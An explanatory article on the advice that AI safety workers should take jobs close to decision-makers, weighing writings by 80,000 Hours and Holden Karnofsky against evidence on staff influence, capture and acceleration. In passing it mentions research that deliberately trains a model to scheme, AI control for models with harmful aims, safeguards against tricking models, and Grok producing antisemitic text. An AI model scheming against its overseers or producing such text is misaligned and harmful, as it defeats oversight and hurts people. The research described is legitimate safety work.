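# Taking jobs close to decision-makers as AI safety career advice

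## What the advice says and who gives it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. People can work on it at companies that build AI, in government, at think tanks, in universities or at small research nonprofits. One well-known piece of career advice is to work where the important decisions are made, in an AI company or a government, even if they can only get a junior post, rather than do abstract research at a distance.

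People mostly associate the advice with 80,000 Hours and Holden Karnofsky. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that publishes career guides, runs a job board and a podcast, and advises people one-to-one. In April 2025 it announced it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025.

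The two are not independent. 80,000 Hours discloses in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources would be. They also disagree more than the short version of the advice suggests.

### Four claims in one

The advice bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

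- Where a person works matters a great deal. Two equally able people can differ widely in leverage (how much one person's work changes an important outcome) depending on how near they sit to a decision-maker. A decision-maker here is a person or body whose choice settles how companies build and release AI or how a state regulates it, such as a company's leadership, a minister or a legislative committee.
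- A junior post is enough. Someone near the bottom of such an institution can already affect what it does.
- Such a post beats conceptual research, meaning research on foundational or strategic questions that has no tie to a particular system, rule or pending decision.
- If the post has little effect now, it leads to one that will. It does so by building career capital: the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs more useful.

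All four concern counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. An intern who answers phones in a senator's office may have no such impact today but be on track for a job with a lot of it. Location could matter a great deal for a senior official and make no difference for a trainee.

The short version summarizes several texts that 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky wrote for different readers over about seven years. None of the texts below combines the four claims into an unqualified rule, and some parts of the short version have much better support than others.

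### Karnofsky from 2021 to 2025

Karnofsky's *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) is career advice for people who give great weight to the long-run future. He offered it as a second perspective alongside that of 80,000 Hours, which tended to map "paths" to particular roles on particular causes. Karnofsky preferred to think about what he called aptitudes, which are types of skill that a person can build in many jobs and apply to many causes, such as running an organisation or explaining ideas to a new audience. He reasoned that whether a job is open on a given path is largely luck, whereas people can often find out fairly directly whether they are good at a type of work. 80,000 Hours introduced his view of careers as "very different" from its own in the podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*.

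For political and bureaucratic careers, he advised readers to first pick an institution where they could be happy and productive for a long time while playing by its rules. They could then try for essentially any job there, perform well by the institution's standards, and move up whatever track it offered, even one unrelated to the long-run future. He measured progress by how quickly and impressively a person advanced. The main question was whether they could keep going, since advancement depends heavily on how long someone stays. This advice doesn't require junior employees to influence anything. It clearly supports taking a junior post because of where it leads, but not the idea that such a post is enough in itself.

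Research on core questions, such as which causes deserve priority or when transformative AI might arrive, was in Karnofsky's view "one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at", because it demands so much self-direction. This was not a criticism of the work, and his examples of people with the aptitude include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the case for worrying about AI. He suggested that people could test their fit without a job offer by picking a question, forming a view, publishing their reasoning, and seeing whether people whose judgement they respect find it useful. He guessed that a year of full-time effort, or two to three years at one day a week, would mostly settle the matter for someone with an excellent fit. The essay therefore supports preferring other work to conceptual research only in the sense that most people who try the research will probably fail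 at it, which leaves open how much a success is worth.

Two years later, Karnofsky published a list of the jobs he most wanted people to pursue, *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), on his blog Cold Takes.

| Job | Karnofsky's reason | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering on AI safety | Making AI without unintended aims, and finding out how dangerous it could become | Takes a lot of talent, though not necessarily a background in AI |
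| Information security | Theft of a powerful model would worsen almost every other risk | Needs expertise, or a willingness to start in a junior role, probably outside AI |
| Other roles at AI companies | Could help a careful company succeed, and teaches people about AI | Could speed up dangerous development |
| Government and the think tanks that advise it | Governments, above all the US government, need good advice on AI | Probably takes a long time to have impact |
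| Political campaigns | Helps put reasonable people in power | Requires a clear view of which politicians to help |
| Forecasting | Good forecasts would improve decisions | The key questions look very hard to forecast |
| "Meta" careers | Help other people learn the issues and find useful jobs | None specific to the category |
| Low-guidance projects, such as developing safety standards | Huge potential if one works | Little mentorship, and a project may make less sense in reality than on paper |

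Jobs near decision-makers are well represented here, but so are forecasting and independent research. Karnofsky thought that working on other technology issues in government could lead to AI work later, the same stepping-stone reasoning as in 2021. He accepted that a valued employee might influence an AI company from inside, but he generally would not advise taking a job mainly for that purpose. He put open-ended conceptual research on new issues and policies among the low-guidance projects and was "hesitant to recommend it as a mainline career option", again because few people can do it without supervision.

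Karnofsky also advised firmly against rushing into a mediocre fit. He wrote that it was better to stay out of AI jobs for a while and build skills. Taking the first available junior job near a decision-maker goes against this advice.

By 2024 one of the low-guidance projects had turned into a set of ordinary jobs. Karnofsky built his next list, *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024), largely around standards for AI. He named:

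- the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, for engineering and cybersecurity;
- fellowships from AAAS (a scientific association), the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, as entry points to US policy jobs;
- Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), for alignment research and for work on policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable;
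- METR, a smaller organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

The reasoning relied on a sequence of steps. First, teams develop tests of what AI systems can do, such as whether a model can explain how to build a bioweapon. Testing then becomes common, through regulation or voluntary action. A bad result triggers protective measures, and eventually an international regime enforces the rules. Many of the jobs on the list, including the ones Karnofsky knew best, contributed to one of these steps.

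This is good support for the claim that location matters, with two qualifications. First, Karnofsky mainly chose organisations with a strong AI focus and at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board, so the list reflects who was hiring at scale as well as who could do the most good. He also disclosed a financial interest, through his wife, in OpenAI and Anthropic. Second, he thought the jobs suited people who knew little about AI, but that doesn't mean they suited junior people. He called the jobs demanding, and many required a strong background in software.

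Holden Karnofsky made his most direct comments on abstract work in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He recalled that around 2016, research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) was almost all theory, because no system was capable enough to be worth much experiment. People could rarely tell whether they were making progress. By 2025, he said, a newcomer could join an organisation, get a manager and a defined task, and find out whether it worked. For example, researchers could deliberately train a model to scheme and then test what stopped it. Karnofsky had once expected little from alignment research, but now wanted to "shovel people into it".

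So he did think that most people should now look beyond theorising. But he was contrasting vague work with well-defined work, not distance from decision-makers with closeness to them. He praised the work of groups including METR, the research group Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, none of which decides how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. The short version of the advice treats concrete work and work close to power as the same thing, though a job can be either one without the other.

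When asked how to choose, Karnofsky emphasised personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to perform and last in a given job. Among options that all seem competitive, he would follow fit and enthusiasm, because beyond a certain point estimates of impact are too noisy to help. He suggested looking first at organisations with many openings, perhaps with some bias towards nonprofits, since companies would otherwise dominate the list. He thought a competitive frontier AI company can reduce risk in ways nobody else can, which supports the location claim for companies, but he did not think everyone in AI safety should work at one.

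Karnofsky had become less enthusiastic about government jobs since 2021, when he suggested that more or less any government career ladder would do. He thought slightly too much effort was going into policy, especially federal policy, at a time when the political environment was not very hospitable, and he warned against assuming that the thing to do is "climbing random ladders in the government". He still called the policy work good, and his doubts were about putting more effort into it. But anyone who cites him in favour of a junior government post is relying on the 2021 text.

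### 80,000 Hours on companies and governments

80,000 Hours published its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It favours roles that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk: safety research, some governance work, the design of company safety policies, and information security. It suggests avoiding most other roles, from building more powerful models to sales and human resources, unless the applicant has real confidence in the company's leadership. 80,000 Hours therefore gives much more weight to the type of work than to proximity alone. It agrees with Karnofsky that a wish to influence the company should not be a big reason to join.

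80,000 Hours also says in the review that career capital can matter more than direct impact early in a career, because direct impact is "likely much lower in a junior role". This supports taking a junior post for what it leads to, and counts against the claim that such a post is enough.

By contrast, 80,000 Hours' 2026 page *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies, whether in research, engineering, policy or operations, that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It does not distinguish between senior and junior staff, and it includes operations, one of the areas that the company review expresses doubts about. But it addresses readers who already work at such a company or expect to soon, so it offers advice on using a position and gives outsiders little reason to seek one.

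On government the organisation has been more consistently positive. In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours urged a significant number of people to build expertise for work on US policy. Its successor, *The US AI policy landscape*, came out in November 2025 and is the closest thing to the short version. Specific people in specific places make AI policy, 80,000 Hours argues there, "so where you work matters enormously". It offers five heuristics for finding the right place:

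- Build career capital first, even in a post that has nothing to do with AI.
- Decide which AI issues matter most and work backwards to the policies, and then the jobs, that could address them.
- Look for institutions with real power. It may be formal, like control of chip exports, or informal, like the trust of a congressional committee.
- Prepare for policy windows, the short periods, often after a crisis, in which a change in policy becomes possible.
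- Consider personal fit, because a poor fit often leads to burnout.

In the guide, 80,000 Hours treats entry-level jobs almost entirely as a way to build career capital. An intern in Congress will not get to specialise in AI risk and will probably spend much of the time on the phones, but will learn how policy works and meet people who matter later. A strong performer might rise from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. This is the most definite form of the stepping-stone claim, since it includes a timescale. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the timescale is a difficulty for readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. They should probably specialise in AI sooner, for instance through a fellowship or a short master's degree instead of a doctorate.

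The same guide names "distance from actual decision makers" as the biggest drawback of think tanks and advocacy groups. It still lists them among its five most promising kinds of institution, along with the White House, federal departments, Congress and state governments. Many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks, so a think tank job can also lead to one closer to decision-makers.

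80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* (2026) is the best source for the claim that jobs close to decision-makers beat research. It argues that ideas matter only if someone in government acts on them, and that putting them into practice is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. *AI safety advocacy*, also from 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that papers do not guarantee that the right people will act. Both arguments are about what is scarce, and neither dismisses research. The government page suggests that research may be a better fit for people who find Washington's culture draining.

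On that page, 80,000 Hours also makes the strongest claim about rank, that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference", because decision-makers often defer to experts such as agency employees and congressional staff. Further down, it generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, since reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. The two passages are compatible if "relatively junior" includes a staffer whose expertise a legislator already trusts but excludes a newcomer at the bottom of a large department. On that reading, 80,000 Hours rejects, at least for the US civil service, Karnofsky's 2021 advice to take essentially any job at the institution and work up from there.

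## The case for working near the decision

Relatively few people decide how a government or company handles AI, and they don't have time to study every issue themselves. The case for working near them is that they rely on the people around them, often at short notice, and that those people then do much of the work of carrying out the decision.

### Government

Politicians deal with far more issues than they can learn about. 80,000 Hours writes that politicians rely heavily on people they trust to help them form a view, and that officials often settle matters in informal conversations. An outsider with a better argument usually isn't part of those conversations. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Nick Marsh judged that as of 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was going on in AI.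 If he is right, a well-informed staffer faces little competition for an official's attention on AI.

Someone also has to turn a decision into rules that work. A president may want to limit exports of AI chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, specifies which chips the limits cover and where companies may send them. 80,000 Hours uses the opioid epidemic to show how this can go wrong. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly addressed prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally produced fentanyl had become the main cause. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI regulation needs able people in government who can adapt it as the threat changes. The example also supports doing research, since somebody has to notice how the threat is changing.

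A separate argument is that policy windows can be short. Twelve days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President Bush signed an order to freeze the assets of terrorist organisations, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about a month later. Getting a government job can take longer. According to 80,000 Hours, federal agencies often take months to hire, and a security clearance, which most White House jobs require, can take a few months to more than a year. Someone who starts applying when a crisis begins will therefore probably arrive after the decision has been made.

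This argument is strongest for sudden crises, because slower policy changes leave plenty of time to change jobs. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1970, six years after the Surgeon General's report linked smoking to lung cancer. 80,000 Hours also mentions the biosecurity specialists who became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived. They had years of expertise and a reputation, which people can also build outside government.

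If a few short periods account for most of what a policy career achieves, it may be worth spending several quiet years in a junior post to be there when one comes. But government jobs have high turnover, and many depend on which party is in power. Someone who burns out, or whose party loses power, a year before such a period will miss the benefit of having waited.

### Evidence from legislatures

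Political scientists have tested whether legislators listen to their staff. Staff influence is hard to measure because effective legislators may simply attract better staff. Montgomery and Nyhan (2021), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, used House employment records to follow staff as they moved between offices. They found that members who exchanged staff from one Congress to the next had similar patterns of legislative effectiveness, and attributed this to the shared staff. They concluded that staff appear to independently and substantially affect how productive legislators are and which policies they favour. LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter* describes the paper as one of the first to quantify the influence of staff.

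This evidence is decent but not decisive, because members may hire from offices that already resemble their own. Also, in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared personal staff were not consistently more likely to vote alike, and by some measures they were less likely to.

Experiments avoid the hiring problem. For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals. He told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he spent a couple of years working for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in a Southern state, prepared briefings on 16 bills, and met about 75 legislators to discuss them. According to the center's summary, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues, so when those colleagues change position, others follow.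 If so, one good briefing can affect other legislators' votes as well as the recipient's.

*Limits of Lobbying* provides the most direct test of deference, covering four field experiments between March 2016 and March 2018, in four legislative sessions across two states. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. The case for working near the decision would predict this, though part of the gap could reflect the particular people involved.

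It is unclear how far these results apply to a newcomer in Washington. The staffer in *Limits of Lobbying* was nonpartisan, whereas jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. Zelizer met privately with the legislators he briefed, and a newcomer may wait years for that access. Experience also seems to matter. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites earlier work that found a positive correlation between the combined experience of an office's staff and the member's legislative record. The evidence moderately supports the claim that trusted staff have influence, but gives much less support to the claim that a junior post is enough to have it.

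### Companies

Safety researchers at a frontier AI company can study models that nobody outside has seen, using more computing power than most universities or nonprofits can afford. They may also work alongside the people who decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For an outside researcher's work to be used, someone at the company has to read it, decide it is worth changing plans for, and build it. An insider's manager has a reason to make that happen.

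In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said he likes working on safety measures inside a company because an idea that sounds good will turn out to have many problems, and an insider can find and fix them until the measure is practical enough to use. Written commitments can also help insiders get resources. He recalled that after Anthropic adopted its responsible scaling policy, its security team reported that it could not comply without more staff, and it got the staff.

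Karnofsky described three routes by which a competitive company could reduce risk beyond its own models. One is to develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for other companies to copy. His example was Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system that makes it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Getting the system to work took a good amount of effort, and making it practical took more. He compared this approach with the campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. He thought perhaps half or more of the pledges had been kept, and that companies had been far easier to move than governments because the change was cheap.

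The record in AI may offer only limited support for this. Training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour, spread across the industry. But Karnofsky acknowledged that some people see them as commercial innovations that made the products more useful. If they are right, the spread of these methods is little evidence that companies will copy a measure that only makes models safer.

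Another route is to make responsibility an advantage in recruiting. If talented people prefer to work at careful companies, competitors that want to hire them must become more careful too, and may come up with safety measures of their own. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that xAI was still operating and apparently hiring after its model Grok called itself Hitler and produced antisemitic text. Karnofsky accepted that some companies would respond less than others, but thought getting the leading companies to improve would still make the world a lot safer.

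The remaining route is to inform the world. A company with powerful and popular models can see how they behave in tests and how people use them, and publish what it finds. For instance, Anthropic built a system called Clio to study usage trends while protecting customers' privacy. This route seems the most robust because it does not depend on competitors copying anything, though the company must be willing to publish.

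Wiblin's main worry in the 80,000 Hours interview was that the least careful company could determine the outcome, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins, so if the leading companies take reasonable precautions, their AI systems can help detect and stop dangerous ones. He recognised that he was assuming the less responsible companies are behind.

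### Near a decision, or only nearby

Most jobs in these institutions are not near any important decision about AI. The White House employs around 2,000 of the executive branch's roughly three million people. At Anthropic, by Karnofsky's account, most of the company works on today's products. A salesperson there has little say in what safeguards the next model gets, unlike a member of the team that writes the responsible scaling policy.

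It is more useful to ask who uses a person's work and whether they can act on it. The intern whom 80,000 Hours expects to spend much of the time answering phones does not meet this standard, despite working near decision-makers. Neither does the new civil servant at the bottom of a large department, a first step that 80,000 Hours generally advises against. Either job may lead to a better one, but that benefit is career capital rather than influence on decisions.

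80,000 Hours rates committee staff above the personal staff of individual members of Congress for influence on AI policy. Personal staff deal with everything that reaches a member's office, including constituents' problems, scheduling and the press. Committee staff specialise and tend to do more of the bill drafting. Committee jobs are harder to get, so people often start by working for a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later.

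The job closest to a decision about AI may not have "AI" in its title. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most policy changes have to be attached to bills that Congress must pass, such as the annual budget or the defence authorisation act. Some offices put much of their effort into bills that exist for show. A staffer on an appropriations committee, which controls funding for agencies and research, could therefore have more effect on AI policy than an aide to a member who often gives speeches about it. 80,000 Hours thinks people tend to underrate appropriations committees.

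Marsh makes a similar point, addressed to the government as an employer. He thinks it would be foolish to put scarce AI experts into narrow roles under senior staff who know little about AI, and recommends small teams with a wide remit. He expects extra expertise to be most useful in the White House and the Commerce Department. An applicant can use the same reasoning to judge a job offer. It may also favor a job outside government, since a think tank researcher whom a committee trusts can be closer to its decisions than most federal employees.

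### A worked comparison with research

Suppose a government will make one important decision about AI, and a person who wants to improve that decision can try to become a staffer or a researcher. For each option, multiplying the chances at each step gives the expected increase in the probability that the government makes the better choice. The numbers that follow are invented, only to show what the comparison between the two depends on.

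| Invented case | Gets into position | Gets through | Shift toward the better choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffer | 0.2 chance of holding a relevant post when the decision comes | 0.1 chance that the decision is open to staff advice | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Researcher | 0.1 chance of a usable finding | 0.1 chance that it reaches the decision-maker | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Better-placed staffer | 0.5 chance of holding a relevant post | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

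The researcher does twice as well as a staffer who has a 0.2 chance of holding a relevant post. The two break even if that chance is 0.4, and the staffer does better if it is 0.5. The chance depends on what separates a post close to the decision from one that is only somewhere nearby, on whether the person stays long enough, and on whether their party is in power. Someone with an offer from the right committee should therefore use a different estimate of that chance than someone hoping to get an internship.

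All the figures have to be counterfactual. If the next applicant would have given the same advice, the staffer's effect on the decision is close to zero. The same is true of a researcher whose finding someone else was about to publish.

People who favour research can fairly reply that the table treats the two jobs as rivals when each makes the other more valuable. A staffer needs something worth proposing, and Zelizer took policy research into his meetings with legislators. To continue with the invented numbers, suppose a staffer in a relevant post raises the chance that the finding reaches the decision-maker from 0.1 to 0.3. The staffer has only a 0.2 chance of being in place, so the average chance becomes 0.14, and the researcher's product rises from 0.002 to 0.0028. The extra 0.0008 is almost as much as the first staffer achieves alone, and neither person could produce it without the other.

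Companies also use ideas from outside. Karnofsky worked on responsible scaling policies with METR before he joined Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that most of the AI regulation that had passed or looked likely to pass borrowed heavily from those policies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious harm even if it has harmful aims. Companies later adopted it. Both ideas depended on outsiders to develop them and company staff to apply them.

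Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that people who get policies adopted are scarcer than researchers. He cites a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three AI governance researchers for every governance advocate. He considers research and advocacy both necessary, but thinks research now has diminishing returns and is most useful if transformative AI is a long way off. He notes that he has no background in policy. His top suggestions in this area are to talk to policymakers and to draft legislation, and people at advocacy groups can do both. A shortage of advocates is therefore a reason for newcomers to do less research, but not necessarily a reason to work in government.

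### Which company to join

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put to Karnofsky the argument that a careful person choosing between frontier AI companies might make the most difference at the most reckless one that will hire them. Karnofsky mentioned "Ten people on the inside", a Redwood Research post about how much even a handful of safety-minded employees might change at a company. He called this a legitimate model, but suggested that of every ten highly talented people focused on safety, eight or nine should go to the most responsible company they can think of, and only one or two elsewhere.

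His reasons were partly that he thinks people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims than when they have to fight for basic precautions in a hostile environment. He has known many people in the field, and his impression, though not based on a survey, was that those who had joined a company because it "needs me more" felt worse about how it had gone.

He also worried about incentives. If more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, being responsible would put a company at a disadvantage in recruiting, and his second route would work in reverse. He had also noticed that when a company's safety staff leave, it moves people who were making its models more capable into safety work. Someone who takes a safety job at a worrying company may just free one of those people to return to their old work.

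Wiblin suggested first making sure that every company has at least a few people who will raise concerns, then letting everyone else go where they will do their best work. This seems better than a fixed ratio, because the first such person at a company probably adds more than the fiftieth. Karnofsky warned that anyone who joins a company where nobody works on safety will have a terrible time.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic strikes a better balance between safety and competition than other companies, so under his rule most of these people would join his own employer, in which he has a financial stake. He offered the rule only as a tentative heuristic. He said people could either ask themselves where they fall among the ten or choose at random.

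## The case against: capture, weak influence and harm

Critics of the advice argue that institutions change the people who join them more than those people change the institutions, and that many of the jobs do harm. Their arguments have had some effect on the advice. 80,000 Hours rewrote its company review in 2024 partly because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about people working at frontier AI companies.

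### Capture

Capture happens when an insider's views or conduct drift toward the interests of the institution that employs them. Conduct can drift while views stay the same, as when someone keeps their doubts but stops voicing them. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described this from experience in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He wanted to explain how able officials with high ideals had produced such a damaging war.

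Thomson wrote that the government did have doubters, but they fell into the "effectiveness" trap. An official's effectiveness is the mix of training, style and connections that makes colleagues listen. Opposing a policy uses some of it up, so the official gives way on one issue to be useful on the next. The same reasoning discourages resignation, because someone who leaves can no longer prevent even a few bad things. Thomson saw this in rich and famous officials near the end of their careers as well as in young ones.

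Saving influence for a more important decision can make sense. But the next decision can always look more important than the current one, and influence has no value if nobody ever uses it.

Thomson also described how the White House made dissenters comfortable. When George Ball, a senior State Department official, began to express doubts, colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They periodically asked for his objections and kept escalating the war. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given him a full hearing. Thomson admitted that he enjoyed it when his boss called him his "favorite dove". Doubters were also good at placating critics, so the government used them for that. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, who had about ten years' experience of Indochina, spent roughly three-quarters of his time on public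 relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and argued unsuccessfully for a question mark after the title.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Complaints tend to have more influence when the people in charge believe that the speaker might leave, so colleagues can safely hear out and ignore an official who they know will never resign.

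Thomson's article is better evidence of how capture works than of how often it happens, because it is one participant's account of one government, with no comparison case in which the doubters quit. Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

The pressures at an AI company are more pleasant, but some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees are influenced by those around them and change their minds for reasons they would not endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a company's safety team, suggests that people should expect their views to move towards the median of the views they read and hear every day. The median employee may well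 be less worried about future systems than a newcomer from the safety field.

Pay adds to the pressure, because compensation usually includes a financial stake in the company and often rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours says some employees therefore leave later than they think they should. It considers this less of a problem at Google DeepMind and Meta, whose shares trade publicly, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employees could only rarely sell theirs when its essay was written.

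An outsider has little way of telling the effectiveness trap from good judgement. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recalled a short period when people in AI safety were very enthusiastic about a licensing regime for AI. He thinks that if Anthropic had backed the idea, it would have badly damaged its own credibility and future influence without bringing licensing about. He may be right, but Thomson's colleagues gave the same kind of reason for keeping quiet.

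Wiblin estimated that Karnofsky's family has a stake in Anthropic, through his wife, worth tens and conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called this "a totally legitimate concern" and said people should not trust someone who speaks from inside a company. He feels that he does not care about money, but does not expect anyone to take his word for it. He would rather people consider whether his arguments make sense and how his views might be distorted. Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information to do this, and Karnofsky agreed that it is hard. It therefore seems reasonable to give more weight to the parts of his case that outsiders can check, such as whether other companies copied a safety measure, than to the parts that depend on what he has seen or heard in private.

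His move to Anthropic is also weak evidence about what others should do. He told Wiblin that much of what a nonprofit has to offer is neutrality, and that because of his marriage nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. Most applicants, unlike him, could lose some perceived neutrality by joining an AI company.

There are reasonable replies to the capture objection. Someone's views may change because their colleagues have good arguments. People outside companies have incentives too, and a nonprofit researcher whose funders and friends all think AI is very dangerous would find it awkward to conclude otherwise. As precautions, 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, staying in close contact with people who focus on catastrophic risks, and being financially ready to quit. By Hirschman's reasoning, savings also make an employee harder to ignore, because the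 employee can afford to leave. Writing down before starting what would be reason enough to resign would probably also help, because people in the effectiveness trap keep putting that judgement off.

### Weak influence

Joe Rogero argues in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (LessWrong forum, 11 June 2025) that someone who avoids capture may still have little effect. When software engineers ask him whether they should take a job at one of these labs, he always says no. He thinks no company is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that commercial pressure distorts what employees believe and which research they do.

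Rogero argues that a newcomer trying to steer a company from inside would have to gain an influential position, avoid capture, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives, and withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. If these steps were independent and someone had a 50% chance at each, they would have about a 6% chance of completing all four.

Some people have the more modest plan of joining a company to warn the world if something goes badly wrong. Rogero has some sympathy for this but doubts that it will work for a newcomer. He expects companies to reserve key information for senior researchers, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. Some people with better access already say privately that they intend to speak out, so one more whistleblower with less access may add nothing. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, because the company will probably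 keep them away from sensitive work afterwards. They may therefore wait too long for stronger evidence. There may also never be a single moment of obvious danger, so evidence that alarms an insider may not persuade a legislator.

Experts in government can also lose access to decision-makers. As Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, Thomson wrote, decisions moved up to cabinet secretaries and presidential assistants, who shut out the specialists and skimmed briefing papers in the back seats of limousines. In a crisis, officials sometimes considered those papers too sensitive for the specialists to review. This counts against the argument that an expert should already be in place when a policy window opens, since being there does not help much if senior staff stop consulting them.

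80,000 Hours partly agrees with Rogero, since it treats influence over a company as a possible bonus rather than a main reason to join. It thinks an employee can sometimes help act as a company's conscience, especially at a smaller one. But it guesses that an employee who wants to do this should spend almost all their working time doing their job well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that an employee may be able to shift their own team's views on safety but will find it much harder to shift the whole organisation's.

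A commenter on Rogero's post objected that outside research is wasted unless a company employs people who can apply it. Rogero replied that he was mainly advising the next person who might join, and that even a company with no alignment researchers could probably use a good enough published method. The second claim seems too optimistic about how easily methods transfer. Anthropic had to do a lot of extra work to make its own Constitutional Classifiers practical, and a method from outside would presumably need at least as much. Still, his point about the next person is sound, since a company that already has a large safety team may gain little from one more member.

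A second commenter accepted that one person's influence is tiny, but replied that if companies have even a 20% chance of making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, someone who raises it to 20.01% has achieved something incredible. That is a one-in-ten-thousand change in an outcome that affects everyone. For someone who accepts the 20%, this fairly answers the claim that small influence is not worth having. However, nobody could detect a change that small, so the person would never know whether they had raised the chance, lowered it or left it alone. The same argument also supports any other job that might shift the outcome by 0.01 percentage points, including jobs far from any decision-maker.

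Rogero objects to only part of the advice. He wants people to avoid organisations that are explicitly trying to build AGI, but he recommends employers including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, government AI security institutes, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research. Someone could follow both Rogero's recommendations and the advice by taking a government job.

### Speeding up AI

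Weak influence matters more if the jobs also do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at frontier companies speed up progress towards transformative AI. Researchers and engineers do this directly, while people who promote products, attract investors or otherwise help the company succeed do it indirectly. Either way, the rest of the world has less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours finds this simple argument very powerful and endorses a rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds up this progress, though it does not think the rule is always decisive.

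It makes several qualifications:

- Jobs aimed at catastrophic risks usually accelerate progress less, and may reduce risk by more than they add. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control but arguably also sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, while noting that people disagree strongly about which research does.
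- Making models larger probably accelerates progress more than fine-tuning them or building applications.
- Delay could make later progress more sudden, because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime.
- If one company is unusually responsible, helping it move faster could reduce the risk from less careful ones.

The point about fine-tuning holds less well now. Less than a year after the 2024 update, Wiblin was asking Karnofsky about the increasing role of reinforcement learning, which companies typically apply after a model's initial training. Someone who takes a "post-training" job because they think it does little to advance the frontier should check what the team does. Jobs can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

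People sometimes reply that if they turned the job down, someone else would do it. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra person means more work gets done. And if the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing it, even if someone else would.

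Another problem with the reply is that if an engineer's harm does not count because someone else would have done the work, then a safety researcher's good does not count either. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that many more people want to join company safety teams than those teams can hire, and that it is unclear how much worse the next candidate would be.

Karnofsky instead asked 80,000 Hours to imagine that everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies and from work on AI capabilities. He expects that progress would slow slightly, but that the remaining companies would get the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, but thinks this withdrawal would be bad on balance. His argument doesn't require each person to be fully replaceable, only that the total delay would be small and that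 losing safety-minded people would do more harm than the delay would do good.

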